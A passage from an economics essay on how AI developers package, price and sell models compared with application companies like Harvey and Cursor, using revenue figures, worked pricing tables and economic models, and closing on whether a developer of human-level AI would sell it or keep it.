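| How the developer sells | Revenue | Tasks served | Cost at $30 a task | Profit |
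|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate products at $90 | $180 | 2 | $60 | $120 |
| One bundle at $100, unlimited use | $200 | 4 | $120 | $80 |
| One product, $60 plus $30 a task | $180 | 2 | $60 | $120 |

A flat $90 subscription with an allowance of one task would also make $120. High inference costs are therefore a reason to meter or limit use, which a company can do while selling a single product.

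Anthropic's prices for companies are close to the last row of the table. According to Sacra, the self-service Enterprise plan costs $20 a month per person, with a minimum of 20 people, plus usage at API rates. Because these rates differ by model, customers can also choose how much to spend on each task. A million tokens of output cost $10 on Sonnet 5.5, $20 on Opus 5.5 and $50 on Fable 5.1, the most capable of the three at the time. OpenAI's subscribers have an allowance that complicated tasks use up faster, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), and administrators can set spending limits for groups of staff.

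### What buyers need besides a model

Buyers' circumstances explain better than pricing why a developer would build one product for hospitals and another for banks. Pricing explains why a developer might have several plans, but the developer could charge hospitals and banks for their usage through the same assistant.

Much of the value of AI at work depends on connecting it to the customer's data and tools. To check a contract against a company's policy, an assistant needs the policy, the earlier contracts, and permission to open both. Someone also has to decide what it may change and who must approve those changes. Sacra mentions that the accounting firm PwC reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days with Claude. Saving that much time requires redesigning the process as well as supplying a model.

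Integration doesn't always need a separate product, though. ChatGPT Work has plugins that connect it to email, calendars, shared files, customer databases and internal systems. The software company Zapier, one of OpenAI's early customers, used it to trace sales enquiries through several such systems and find where staff had failed to follow them up. Zapier said this revealed potential sales worth at least $1 million. A specialised product has more to offer when the connections are hard to make or the data are hard to get, as with an old hospital records system or a private archive of case law.

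The way organisations approve and buy things can also lead a company to sell nearly the same product in several versions. In the United States, a hospital that shares patients' records with an outside company generally needs a contract, called a business associate agreement, in which the company accepts legal duties to protect them. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Debuts Suite of Solutions for Healthcare* reports that eligible API customers can apply to OpenAI for such an agreement, and that physicians tested ChatGPT for Healthcare over several rounds by trying to make it fail. A hospital may need both the agreement and the testing before it will consider the price.

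Government buyers have their own requirements. GZERO Media's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Gov* describes a product similar to ChatGPT's enterprise version, with security features that OpenAI said could handle "non-public, sensitive information". Only government buyers can get ChatGPT Gov, but officials could use it for the same general tasks as company employees using the enterprise version, such as drafting a letter, summarising a report or writing a short program.

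Professional liability gives buyers a reason to prefer specialised products. A lawyer who files a document that cites invented cases is responsible to the client and the court, even if software wrote it. The lawyer therefore has reason to want a tool that shows its sources, records what it did, and comes with test results for that kind of document. A company that sells only legal tools can more easily provide these.

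But a specialised product may increase the seller's own legal risk, because a company that markets a tool for reviewing contracts has told buyers that it is suitable for that work. The law is also unsettled for products that act on a customer's behalf. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organization using it, or whether contracts that limit liability will be enforceable. Anthropic also warns that human reviewers may not keep pace with agents, and that a severe enough incident could exceed what insurers can cover. A developer might respond by selling narrower products, or by selling access to the model and leaving other companies to take the risk.

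### Approval for a stated use

Medical device regulation is the clearest case of a rule that divides products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The maker has to state an intended use, such as flagging head scans that may show bleeding so a radiologist looks at them sooner, and provide evidence that the software is safe and effective for that use. FDA authorisation covers the stated use. The maker needs new evidence, and usually a new authorisation, if it later wants the software to find lung tumours.

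A general assistant fits this process badly because its maker can't list everything people will use it for, let alone test each use in patients. It also changes too often. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. A device maker may have to apply again if its software changes in a way that could significantly affect safety, although the FDA can approve a plan for certain changes in advance. This is one reason some developers of medical products prefer a model that never changes, such as MedGemma.

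US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from the authorisation requirement, if they can check the basis of its advice for themselves, but it doesn't exempt software that analyses medical images. A tool that answers a doctor's question with references to published studies can therefore often be sold without authorisation, while a tool that reads X-rays can't. Specialised models also have their best-documented advantage in analysing images, so both the law and the technology favour narrow products in radiology.

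Even where each use needs its own application for approval, a company could build ten authorised devices on one general-purpose model, provided it kept that model fixed and tested each device. Lawyers' demands for sources and hospitals' demands for contracts don't require separate models either. These reasons therefore support the packaging claim more strongly than they support Drexler's original picture of separately trained services.

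### What the developers sell

By 2026 the leading developers had long lists of products. The menu on Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, from September, lists the general assistant, Claude, and the coding agent, Claude Code, among the main products. A separate "specialized" heading covers Claude Security, which looks for flaws in software, and Claude Science. The menu also lists versions for the Chrome browser and Microsoft 365, and pages for eight sectors, including healthcare, government and nonprofits. A page for nonprofits doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic makes a separate product for them, which makes the products harder to count.

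PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) cites a higher count from the technology publication The Information, which had identified 13 industry-specific tools from Anthropic by June. The list began with Claude Code in February 2025, and the additions in May 2026 were Claude for Legal, Claude for Small Business and agents for financial services. Several of these tools compete with companies that pay to use Anthropic's models.

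Counting 13 tools overstates the evidence for the packaging claim. Tools for writing software or for small businesses aren't specific to an industry, since companies in every industry write software and small businesses are defined by their size. Anthropic's website lists Claude for Legal among its plugins, so a law firm that uses it is adding to the general assistant. If a product is something buyers choose and pay for separately, Claude for Legal looks more like a feature than a product.

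OpenAI has a similar range. Its business page advertises ChatGPT for Financial Services, which combines financial data with AI for research and client work. HLTH (2026), an organiser of health industry events, reported the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians in April. According to its home page, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research in the same month. The name suggests a specialised model, whereas most of the other products are named as forms of ChatGPT.

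Google has less need to persuade people to open a new product because, as Sacra points out, it can build its Gemini models into Search, Android, Chrome and the Google Workspace office software, which people already use. The same model can then reach a buyer as a summary above some search results, a chat app or a button in a spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet user may not think of this as buying AI.

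| Developer | General assistant | Made for one kind of work | Made for one kind of buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Claude Code, Claude Security, Claude Science | Claude for Legal, Claude for Small Business |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, including ChatGPT Work | Codex, GPT-Rosalind | ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Financial Services, ChatGPT Gov |
| Google | Gemini app | Antigravity (coding), MedGemma (medical images and text) | Business and school editions of Google Workspace |

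The products in the third column are better described as applications than those in the last column, which are mostly a general assistant with different contracts, security, connections or data. A nurse might use ChatGPT for Healthcare to draft both a discharge letter and a staff rota. If the hospital would otherwise have bought ordinary ChatGPT, OpenAI has separated out a group of customers but changed the product little.

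Even the third column is less firm than it looks. OpenAI said in July that more than 5 million people used Codex every week, and that more than 1 million of them now used it for work other than software development. Those users were using a product built for programmers as a general agent.

A developer can also split one model into two products mainly for safety reasons, rather than to charge different prices. Sacra says that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos has different safeguards and is available only through programmes for trusted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

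### Where the money comes from

Revenue is better evidence of how AI is sold than product lists, which show what developers hope to sell. The most detailed figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's first public sale of shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October and amended in November. Franzen reports that revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, with 80% from usage-based sales. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was about $17 billion in that quarter alone.

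Sacra's figures for the first nine months divide Anthropic's revenue into $26.3 billion from usage charges (79%) and $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21%). This split doesn't show how much customers spent on specialised applications and how much on the general product, because each category includes both. Subscribers can use their allowance on Claude Code as well as on the general assistant. Usage charges cover most of the general assistant's use by Enterprise customers' staff, but they also cover an application company's use of Claude to run a legal tool, which a law firm buys as a specialised product.

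The best available sales figure for a single product is for Claude Code, which passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion in February, according to an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The analyst also called it the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's revenue for the first quarter was $4.73 billion, or about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in at least an eighth of it. Programming's share of revenue is probably much larger, since other companies' coding tools also run on Claude.

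Anthropic's revenue follows the same pattern as the versioning example, with a few buyers paying far more than the rest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September. Sacra estimates that these customers accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue in that period, and that about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. On average, that is about $2.2 million for each large customer and $230 for each small one.

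Most of that gap comes from how much people use, though, not from a high-priced professional version. Sacra also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. A flat subscription would have captured little of that growth. Charging by usage let Anthropic capture it without having to predict which industries would want more.

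Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, about 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second. Only part of this spending went to serving customers, but it still shows why a developer would hesitate to sell unlimited use of everything for one price.

Usage-based revenue is easy to lose, because a customer that only sends requests to a model can leave quickly. This may push developers towards applications. Franzen notes that many of Anthropic's customers have made no long-term commitment, while Anthropic has to pay for computing capacity for years, whether it uses it or not. Sacra says that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new model comes out. Leaving is harder for a customer that has connected a product to its files, trained its staff and set up approvals. A general assistant that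 connects well to a customer's files might keep customers just as well, so developers have a reason to sell more than the model, but not necessarily to sell many separate products.

### The pull towards one assistant

General assistants have gained very large audiences even as specialised tools have multiplied, which suggests that buyers do not prefer separate tools. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, and that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in the same month. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI launches small business program*, reports that ChatGPT Work and Codex had 10 million users in July, about 1% of ChatGPT's audience.

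General products have won most of the use, but audience figures don't show that they have also won most of the spending. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30% of US internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, 21.8% Gemini and 5.4% Claude. Yet Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion in November and says OpenAI's was heading for about $70 billion. Anthropic was earning more despite its smaller audience because most people who use general assistants pay nothing and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

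Some business spending also goes to general products. Sacra says that Deloitte, a consulting firm full of specialists, has made Claude, a general assistant, available to more than 470,000 employees. It would be more useful to know whether Deloitte's tax advisers and auditors have since given up any of their specialised software.

Developers have started to merge their products. eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop 'Superapp' Push* reports that OpenAI built ChatGPT, the Codex coding agent and the Atlas web browser separately until its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in late 2025 to stop the product sprawl. In July 2026 OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app. It put a browser inside ChatGPT and began to retire Atlas.

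Anthropic followed in September by combining its chatbot with Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks. It also made Claude Design, previously a separate product, available in every conversation. *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026) explains that users don't want to work out which AI product to open or to copy the details of a task from one to another. It adds that combining products gives the developer a more direct relationship with users, more of their time, and a subscription that can include more premium features.

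This is the bundling argument, except that the tools are also worth more together. An assistant that has just researched a company can write the presentation without the user explaining everything again. In the earlier example, buyer A valued legal help and coding at $100 together, but if each tool improved the other, the pair might be worth $120. The bundle would then bring in $240 and make $120 after serving costs, as much as the separate products.

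Agents are still expensive to run. Nolan cites a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study which found that coding tasks done by agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat. At list prices, a 1,000-token exchange on Opus 5.5 would cost between 0.4 and 2 cents, depending on how much of it was input, so one 1,000 times as long would cost between $4 and $20. One such task could cost as much as a month of Claude Pro, although discounts for repeated input would reduce the bill and Anthropic's own costs may be lower. A merged assistant that handed simple questions to an agent by default could quickly become expensive, so the merged products keep their usage limits.

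Neither company has merged everything. Codex has its own view within the ChatGPT app, and programmers can make it the first thing they see. Claude Code remains a separate product for now. Programmers use it in the command line and in their code editors, where they already work, and a chat window would be a poor substitute. A chat window might also be a poor substitute for a lawyer who works mostly in Microsoft Word, but Anthropic offers a version of Claude inside Microsoft 365, which the lawyer can also use to write a budget.

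## Will developers or other companies sell the specialised applications?

A law firm that wants AI to review contracts can buy a tool from Anthropic, which trains the model inside it, or from Harvey, an application company whose legal software runs on models it buys from developers. Advanced AI could be sold as many specialised applications in either case. But if developers make most of these sales, a few companies will sell nearly all AI products, and if application companies do, developers will mostly supply thousands of other sellers.

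### A technology that depends on other people's inventions

Economists have studied how companies divided this work in earlier technologies. In the 1990s, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general purpose technology" for products such as computers. Bresnahan's later chapter, *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, defines one as a technology that is widely used, can keep improving, and makes new inventions possible in the industries that use it. People got most of the benefits of electric motors, for example, from the machine tools, lifts and refrigerators that other companies designed around them.

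Better motors made more of these machines worth designing, and sales of the machines paid for better motors. Similarly, better AI models can make more applications worth building, and sales of the applications can pay for better models. But model developers and application companies each pay for work that partly benefits the other, so either may do too little of it.

Suppose a legal software company could adapt a developer's model to contract work for $10 million and earn $16 million from the resulting tool. If the developer charges half of that revenue, the company keeps $8 million, which is less than its costs, so it won't build the tool and the developer earns nothing. If the developer charges a quarter, the company makes a profit of $2 million and the developer earns $4 million. The developer could charge up to $6 million before the company would lose money.

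The developer could also build the tool itself. If it could do so for $10 million, it would make $6 million, no more than it could have earned in fees. If it knew less about law and had to spend $13 million, it would make only $3 million. A developer that knew all these figures would therefore enter only the markets where it could adapt the model more cheaply than anyone else. In practice, the developer posts one price list for every industry. Its prices are too high for some tools to be worth building and leave large profits to the sellers of others. The developer has the most reason to compete with those profitable sellers.

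### When to supply everyone

Conti, Gambardella and Novelli (2019), in *Specializing in Generality*, argue that a company should take two decisions together. One is whether to make its technology useful in many markets or tailor it to a few. The other is whether to supply companies that make final products or to make those products itself. A general technology goes naturally with supplying others when

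(profit from supplying many markets − profit from supplying a few) ≥ (profit from entering many markets − profit from entering a few)

The figures below, in millions of dollars, are invented to show how this works.

| How the company sells | A few markets, tailored technology | Many markets, general technology | Gain from generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies other companies | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Makes final products for the first time | 5 | 6 | 1 |
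| Makes final products, with sales channels it can reuse | 5 | 14 | 9 |

A company that has never made final products does best by supplying many markets, which earns it $10 million. A company with factories, salespeople or distributors it can reuse would earn more by entering those markets itself. IDEO, a design company, supplied many markets by selling one general design method to clients in electronics, robotics and clothing. 3M instead entered markets itself, using its knowledge of adhesives to make products for homes, offices and health care.

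A supplier gains a lot from a technology that suits many markets if buyers are divided fairly evenly among them. If most buyers are in one or two markets, the supplier does better to tailor the technology to those.

Conti and colleagues tested both predictions on US laser companies between 1993 and 2001. Some made lasers as components, some made finished systems such as scanners, and some made both. During this period, some states introduced a regulation that raised the cost of making finished systems. Companies in those states moved towards selling general lasers as components, compared with companies in other states, in the circumstances the theory predicted. This is good evidence about lasers, but it covers only one industry.

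OpenAI and Anthropic began much like the companies in the table's first row, as research laboratories with no staff who knew how to sell to hospitals or banks. They now have subscribers, sales teams and engineers who work inside customers' offices, so according to the theory they have more reason to enter markets than they did a few years ago. Demand for AI is also uneven, with programming far ahead of most other uses, so it makes sense that both companies built coding agents early.

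Entering a market is also cheaper for AI developers than it was for a laser company, which had to design and manufacture a new machine. *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over* (Monasterio, 2026) reports that Anthropic released 11 plugins for its office agent, Cowork, in January 2026, including one for legal work. Such a plugin may be a thin product, but releasing it is a cheap way to find out whether lawyers want it.

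### What happened in computing

Early electronic devices, such as radios, each did one job. Even ENIAC, a theoretically universal computer from 1946, mostly calculated artillery tables, because its operators had to rewire it for other work. Computers that stored their instructions could change tasks without rewiring. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes how sales of universal processors then paid for better processors, which attracted more buyers. By one estimate it cites, processor performance has improved about 400,000-fold since 1971.

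Specialised chips were a poor investment while universal chips were improving so quickly. If a specialised chip is twice as fast as a universal one, and universal chips improve by 48% a year, they catch up in less than two years. At 8% a year, the rate between 2008 and 2013, catching up takes nine years. Buyers of a specialised chip also have to cover its development cost, which was about $80 million in 2018 for a chip using the latest technology. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a company would have to make before specialising paid off.

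| Advantage of the specialised chip | Universal chips improve 48% a year | Universal chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as fast | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

They argue that this shift can reinforce itself. As buyers with suitable work move to specialised chips, universal processors lose the sales that paid for their improvement, so they improve even more slowly and more buyers leave. Work that gains little from specialisation, or has too small a market to pay for its own chip, stays on universal processors that barely improve.

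The same arithmetic should apply to specialised AI models. As long as each new general-purpose model is much better than the last, a company that retrains one for law may have only months to earn back the cost before a newer general model overtakes it, as happened to OpenAI's o1-ioi in programming contests. If progress in general models slowed sharply, a modest advantage would last for years and many more specialised models would be worth training.

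But general products haven't declined along with the universal processor. Specialised circuits fill much of a smartphone's chip, yet the phone is still a single product that nearly everyone buys for many uses. Specialised parts can also find general uses. Graphics processors were originally made for images, but researchers reworked their algorithms to suit these processors, which became standard equipment for training general-purpose AI.

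The history of software is a useful guide to who will sell the applications. Microsoft supplied Windows to independent software companies and also competed with them, most successfully in programs that almost every office needed. In the 1990s its word processor and spreadsheet displaced the market leaders, WordPerfect and Lotus 1-2-3. It had less success in personal finance, where Intuit's Quicken outlasted Microsoft Money, and it left engineering design largely to companies such as Autodesk.

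The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* compares Anthropic's recent conduct with how Microsoft and Google used their platforms to favour their own applications. Courts later found that both held illegal monopolies. The comparison is a useful warning, but an application company today can choose among several developers with similar models, whereas a software company in 1995 could hardly ignore Windows.

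### What each side can offer

The developer's most obvious advantage is cost, because an application company pays list price for each request while the developer pays only to run the model. The developer can also design a product around a model before outsiders have seen it, and use the product's failures to decide what to train the next model on. It can also limit what customers do with a model, as Anthropic did in June for customers building their own AI.

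An application company knows more than a model developer about the work its product is for. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that the makers of CoCounsel, a legal assistant, fine-tuned a model on about 30,000 legal questions, which lawyers and engineers refined over six months. An application company can also use whichever model suits each task. The coding tool Cursor combines models from several developers, whereas a developer would have little reason to put a rival's model in its own product.

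*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) argues that a general model moves the complicated part of a job out of the user's sight rather than removing it. Its example is Debrief, a tool that gives financial advisers at Morgan Stanley a meeting summary, a draft email and updated client records within seconds, work that used to take an adviser half an hour. The tool depends on regulated data systems, procedures for controlling the model's risks, and a group of specialists who oversee it. A company that had already provided all this for ten other banks would have a head start.

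That company can also be the customer itself. A large bank like Morgan Stanley can afford to do much of this work with a rented model. So can Klarna, a payments company that said its customer-service bot handled 2.3 million chats in a month, the work of 700 human agents. Application companies therefore compete with their largest customers' own engineers as well as with developers.

Developers can also learn what their customers know. Semafor reported in July that companies were worried about the engineers developers send to help them install AI, because these engineers learn in detail how a bank or a retailer works. OpenAI and Anthropic say they won't use what they learn to replace their customers. Even if they keep to this, their engineers will have learned which problems banks find hardest, which is useful to anyone designing a product for banks.

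### Customers who became competitors

On 11 June 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic's industry tools threatened companies that build products on its models. Anthropic used to warn customers before it launched products that might compete with theirs, but according to PYMNTS' summary of the report, it no longer always does.

The clearest case concerns Figma, which makes design software. According to The Decoder's account of the report, Anthropic asked Figma and Canva to be partners in the launch of Claude Design, then shortly before the release added features that made it compete directly with their products. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, later said that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications".

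Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026), a newsletter summary, adds that Anthropic's new legal and financial features were aimed at startups such as Harvey and Rogo. It also says that Anthropic's move to usage-based pricing raised customers' bills, and that companies such as Uber limited their staff's usage.

The application companies responded partly by stressing advantages that a developer would find hard to copy and that don't depend on having a better model. Some told The Information that their products fit how their industries work and meet requirements such as letting a customer monitor what the AI does. Others pointed out that they offer models from several developers.

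Anthropic has since been more open about its intentions. Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026) reported in October that the company might "from time to time" compete with these startups in "select categories". In the same month, it was offering startups a free year of its Team plan and $1,000 in credits, according to Hale's *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team* (2026). The two policies are compatible, because a developer that plans to enter a few markets still wants customers in all the others. But a startup can't easily tell in advance whether the developer will enter its market.

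The results so far are mixed.

| Application company | Anthropic's competing product | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (programming) | Claude Code | Claude Code overtook it in revenue, but Cursor is still a customer |
| Figma (design) | Claude Design | It withdrew from the launch |
| Harvey (law) | Legal features in Claude | Its co-founder says it processed 14 times as many tokens as six months earlier |
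| Thomson Reuters (legal and business information) | Legal plugin for Cowork | Its shares fell by as much as 18% |
| LegalZoom (online legal services) | Legal plugin for Cowork | Its shares fell by nearly 20% |

Harvey's figure is weak evidence of success. Agents use far more tokens than simple chat, so the figure could rise steeply without any new customers, and the company's costs would rise with it. The falls in share prices reflect investors' fears in the days after Anthropic released the plugins, before many lawyers could have cancelled anything. Renewal rates would be much better evidence, especially among law firms that already have Claude.

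Most of the people who have commented publicly have a financial interest in the answer. Martin Casado, an investor who predicted that only developers would have access to the most powerful models, sits on Cursor's board. Quinn Slack, who warned that a single winner could "stomp their customers", runs the coding startup Amp. Alex Karp, who said that businesses were furious about paying for tokens while losing their know-how, runs Palantir, which sells its own software for using AI with company data.

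Anthropic's defenders also have an interest in the question. Syed Mohiuddin, its head of healthcare, told a venture-capital event that Claude Code hadn't killed Cursor or Replit, another coding company. That is true, but it is consistent with Claude Code having overtaken Cursor, because an application company in a fast-growing market can lose its lead and still sell more every month. Application companies will face a harder test when growth slows and the developer has to take customers from other companies.

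### How open-weight models change the bargain

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. It gives an application company an alternative if a developer raises prices, restricts access or enters the company's market. A customer can also run it without sending any data to the developer.

The price difference can be very large. *Why Anthropic Freaked Out the AI Industry This Week* (2026) compared Anthropic's Fable 5 with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that performed nearly as well in one ranking. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Xiaomi's model cost 43 cents and 87 cents. A contract review that used a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $15 on Fable 5 and about 52 cents on Xiaomi's model.

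An open-weight model can reduce the developer's price even if nobody switches to it. Suppose a law firm would pay an application company $20 for that review if it used Fable 5, but only $10 if it used Xiaomi's open-weight model. Ignoring other costs, the application company makes $5 after paying Anthropic $15 for Fable 5, or $9.48 after paying $0.52 for Xiaomi's model. It will switch unless Anthropic cuts its charge to $10.52, which is the price of Xiaomi's model plus the extra $10 the law firm would pay for Fable 5's work. If mistakes were so expensive that the firm would pay only $4 for the weaker review, the application company would make only $3.48 by switching, and Anthropic could go on charging $15.

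Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that some companies were reconsidering their spending on AI and looking into cheaper models. According to Semafor, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had doubled their share of tokens in six months on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably quicker to change models than most large companies.

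Grogan (2026) makes the most extreme version of this argument in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, claiming that open-weight models have turned general-purpose models into a commodity and that application companies will displace the developers that supply them. One of his main examples is DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments. His forecast has also held up badly since he published it in March, with Anthropic's revenue reaching about $17 billion in the third quarter alone. He seems right that developers face strong pressure on prices, but wrong that this has stopped customers from paying extra for the best models.

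Customers stay with a product partly because of the work they have already done to adopt it. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, says that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months but that switching costs last longer. It notes that Claude Code has become part of customers' systems for testing and releasing software, and that a cheaper model doesn't replace this integration. However, an application company could build the same integration around an open-weight model, so switching costs protect whichever company did the integrating.

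*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses switching costs with a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, an established developer sets its fee and decides how open to be, and an application company adapts the developer's AI model for its users. In the second, a rival developer appears and the application company can switch. "Openness" here covers documentation and tools as well as downloadable parameters. Greater openness makes the established developer's AI model easier to adapt, but also makes the rival's easier to adopt later.

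The application company learns from how customers use its product. For example, the seller of a coding tool sees which suggestions programmers accept and uses this to adjust the tool to how the model tends to behave. The developer's best strategy depends on how much of this learning applies only to its own model.

| Learning that applies only to the developer's model | Fee | Openness | Application company's choice in the second period |
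|---|---|---|---|
| Little | High | Full | Switches to the rival |
| More | High | Restricted | Stays |
| A great deal | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

A developer may therefore charge a low price to keep an application company as a customer. Keeping the company is harder if it can apply its experience to another developer's model, so application companies have a good reason to write tests and organise data in ways that don't depend on one developer, even if this takes longer at first.

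Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the developer and the application company merge. The fee between them disappears, so the merged company adapts the model more thoroughly, but it gives up the chance to use a rival's model that might be cheaper to adapt. Merging raises the two companies' joint profit and benefits consumers if learning is strong enough, but can lower profit and harm consumers if learning is weak. Xu and colleagues assume that the quality of the underlying models stays fixed and that there is only one application company. They don't consider a developer that competes with a company while still supplying it, as happened to Cursor.

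In Qian and colleagues' mathematical model, two application companies compete, and both have to buy from a single developer. They find that when computing gets cheaper, consumers gain and the developer's profit rises, while the application companies' profits may fall. Cheaper fine-tuning helps both companies improve their products, so they can end up spending more without either gaining an advantage. Policies that strengthen competition over quality also raise the developer's profit and lower the application companies' profits.

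This model has only one developer, so nobody in it can switch to an open-weight alternative. If there were one, both application companies could use it on the same terms, and competition could make them pass much of the saving on to their customers. Open-weight models strengthen an application company's position against its supplier but don't protect it from a startup that downloads the same model.

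### Which markets will developers enter?

Developers have strong financial reasons to enter more markets. Monasterio reports that Anthropic's filings show about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The payments are spread over many years, but Anthropic will need much more revenue to meet them, and Monasterio expects the company to enter nearly every category of software as a result.

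Monasterio runs Kalepa, an AI company that serves insurers, and thinks application companies will survive if they have something a developer can't copy, such as physical assets, private data or a reputation for reliability in work where mistakes are expensive. Kalepa has an interest in this conclusion, since insurance offers the last two. The conclusion is still plausible, and it fits how Intuit held on to the personal finance market.

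On this reasoning, developers should do best in large markets where customers need much the same thing and the necessary data are easy to get, most obviously programming, but also presentations and routine office documents. Developers also avoid paying list price to run their own models, so they can undercut other companies when running the model makes up most of a product's price. That advantage is worth little when running the model is a small part of the price, as it may be for a hospital system that takes a year to install.

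Independent sellers have better prospects where customers' records are private, where rules differ from place to place, or where buyers insist on being able to change models. They also need developers to keep competing. If one developer had a model far better than every alternative, it could charge application companies almost everything that model was worth to them, or keep the best version for its own products. If several similar models are on sale, a developer that treats its customers badly will lose them to another.

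AI developers may not make specialised products for many small markets because there are too many to cover. The 13 tools that The Information counted appeared over about 15 months, or roughly ten a year, while the official classification of US businesses lists about 1,000 industries. AI that writes software will speed up development, but a product also needs people to sell it, support it and keep up with the industry's rules. A company that sells software to dentists probably has less to fear from a dental edition of Claude than from a general assistant that can manage appointments and insurance forms for any small business.

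## Would a developer of human-level AI sell it or keep it?

Even if a developer couldn't make products for a thousand industries, it could use human-level AI to enter some of them itself. It could design drugs, trade shares or sell insurance, and refuse to let competitors use the model. It could also use the model for AI research and build a better one. People outside the company would then encounter human-level AI only through the drugs and insurance policies it helped make, and nobody would be selling the AI itself, either as a general product or as specialised applications.

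### The case for keeping it

Suppose an engineering firm pays a developer $1 million a year for AI that adds $3 million to the firm's income. The firm keeps the other $2 million because it supplies things the AI can't, such as engineers who check the designs and managers who win the contracts. If the AI could do their work too, the developer could start its own engineering firm and keep all $3 million. As AI improves, customers contribute less, and the developer has less reason to share the income with them.

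The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "fully general tech company" for a company that could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year's effort, if its board and chief executive chose to. Unlike definitions of human-level AI, the term describes the abilities of a company rather than a system. A company still qualifies if it has the ability but decides not to use it, perhaps to avoid regulators. In 2021 Critch predicted that the first such company would appear between 2030 and 2035, and a year later changed this to between 2027 and 2033. Critch also thought it might appear before human-level AI.

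Human-level AI might not be enough to make a company fully general, though. To lead the hospital business within a year, a developer would need buildings, licences, nurses and patients' trust, and AI that does cognitive work supplies none of these directly. A developer that could enter any one industry in a year also might not be able to enter all of them in the same year. Critch's idea therefore gives a developer a reason to keep its model for a few very profitable businesses, but much less reason to stop selling it to everyone else.

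Trading in financial markets is one of the businesses that need little besides good thinking. A developer could start with a brokerage account and some capital, but its profits wouldn't grow in proportion to its effort, because a large trader's own orders move prices against it.

Using a model for AI research is a better reason to keep it. The developer already has the staff, the data and the computers, and doesn't need a customer's permission to start. If a new model makes research go 50% faster, a year's work takes eight months, and the developer gains four months on rivals that don't have the model. It gains much less if those rivals can rent the model too.

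*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that sells its early models but uses them heavily for its own research. In January 2027 it has a model called Agent-2, which could triple the pace of its work on better training methods. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, citing the dangers, though its main reason is that it wants to concentrate on research. In July, after rivals have released models close to the one OpenBrain had in January, it announces that it has achieved AGI and sells Agent-3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of its newest model.

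So OpenBrain goes back to selling after about six months, although its customers never get its best model. This is more believable than permanent secrecy, because keeping a model for research is an investment that brings in money only if the developer eventually sells the improved model or uses it in a business.

### Dividing 100 units of computing capacity

A developer can run copies of the same model for its customers and for itself, but it has to divide its computing capacity between the two. Suppose it has 100 units of capacity, and each unit it sells to customers earns $1 million. The first 20 units it uses internally are worth $3 million each, the next 20 are worth $1.2 million each, and any beyond that are worth $0.5 million each. The value falls because the company uses its best research ideas and business opportunities first.

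The developer should keep a unit as long as it is worth more inside the company than the $1 million a customer would pay. It therefore keeps 40 units and sells 60, which brings in

20 × $3 million + 20 × $1.2 million + 60 × $1 million = $144 million

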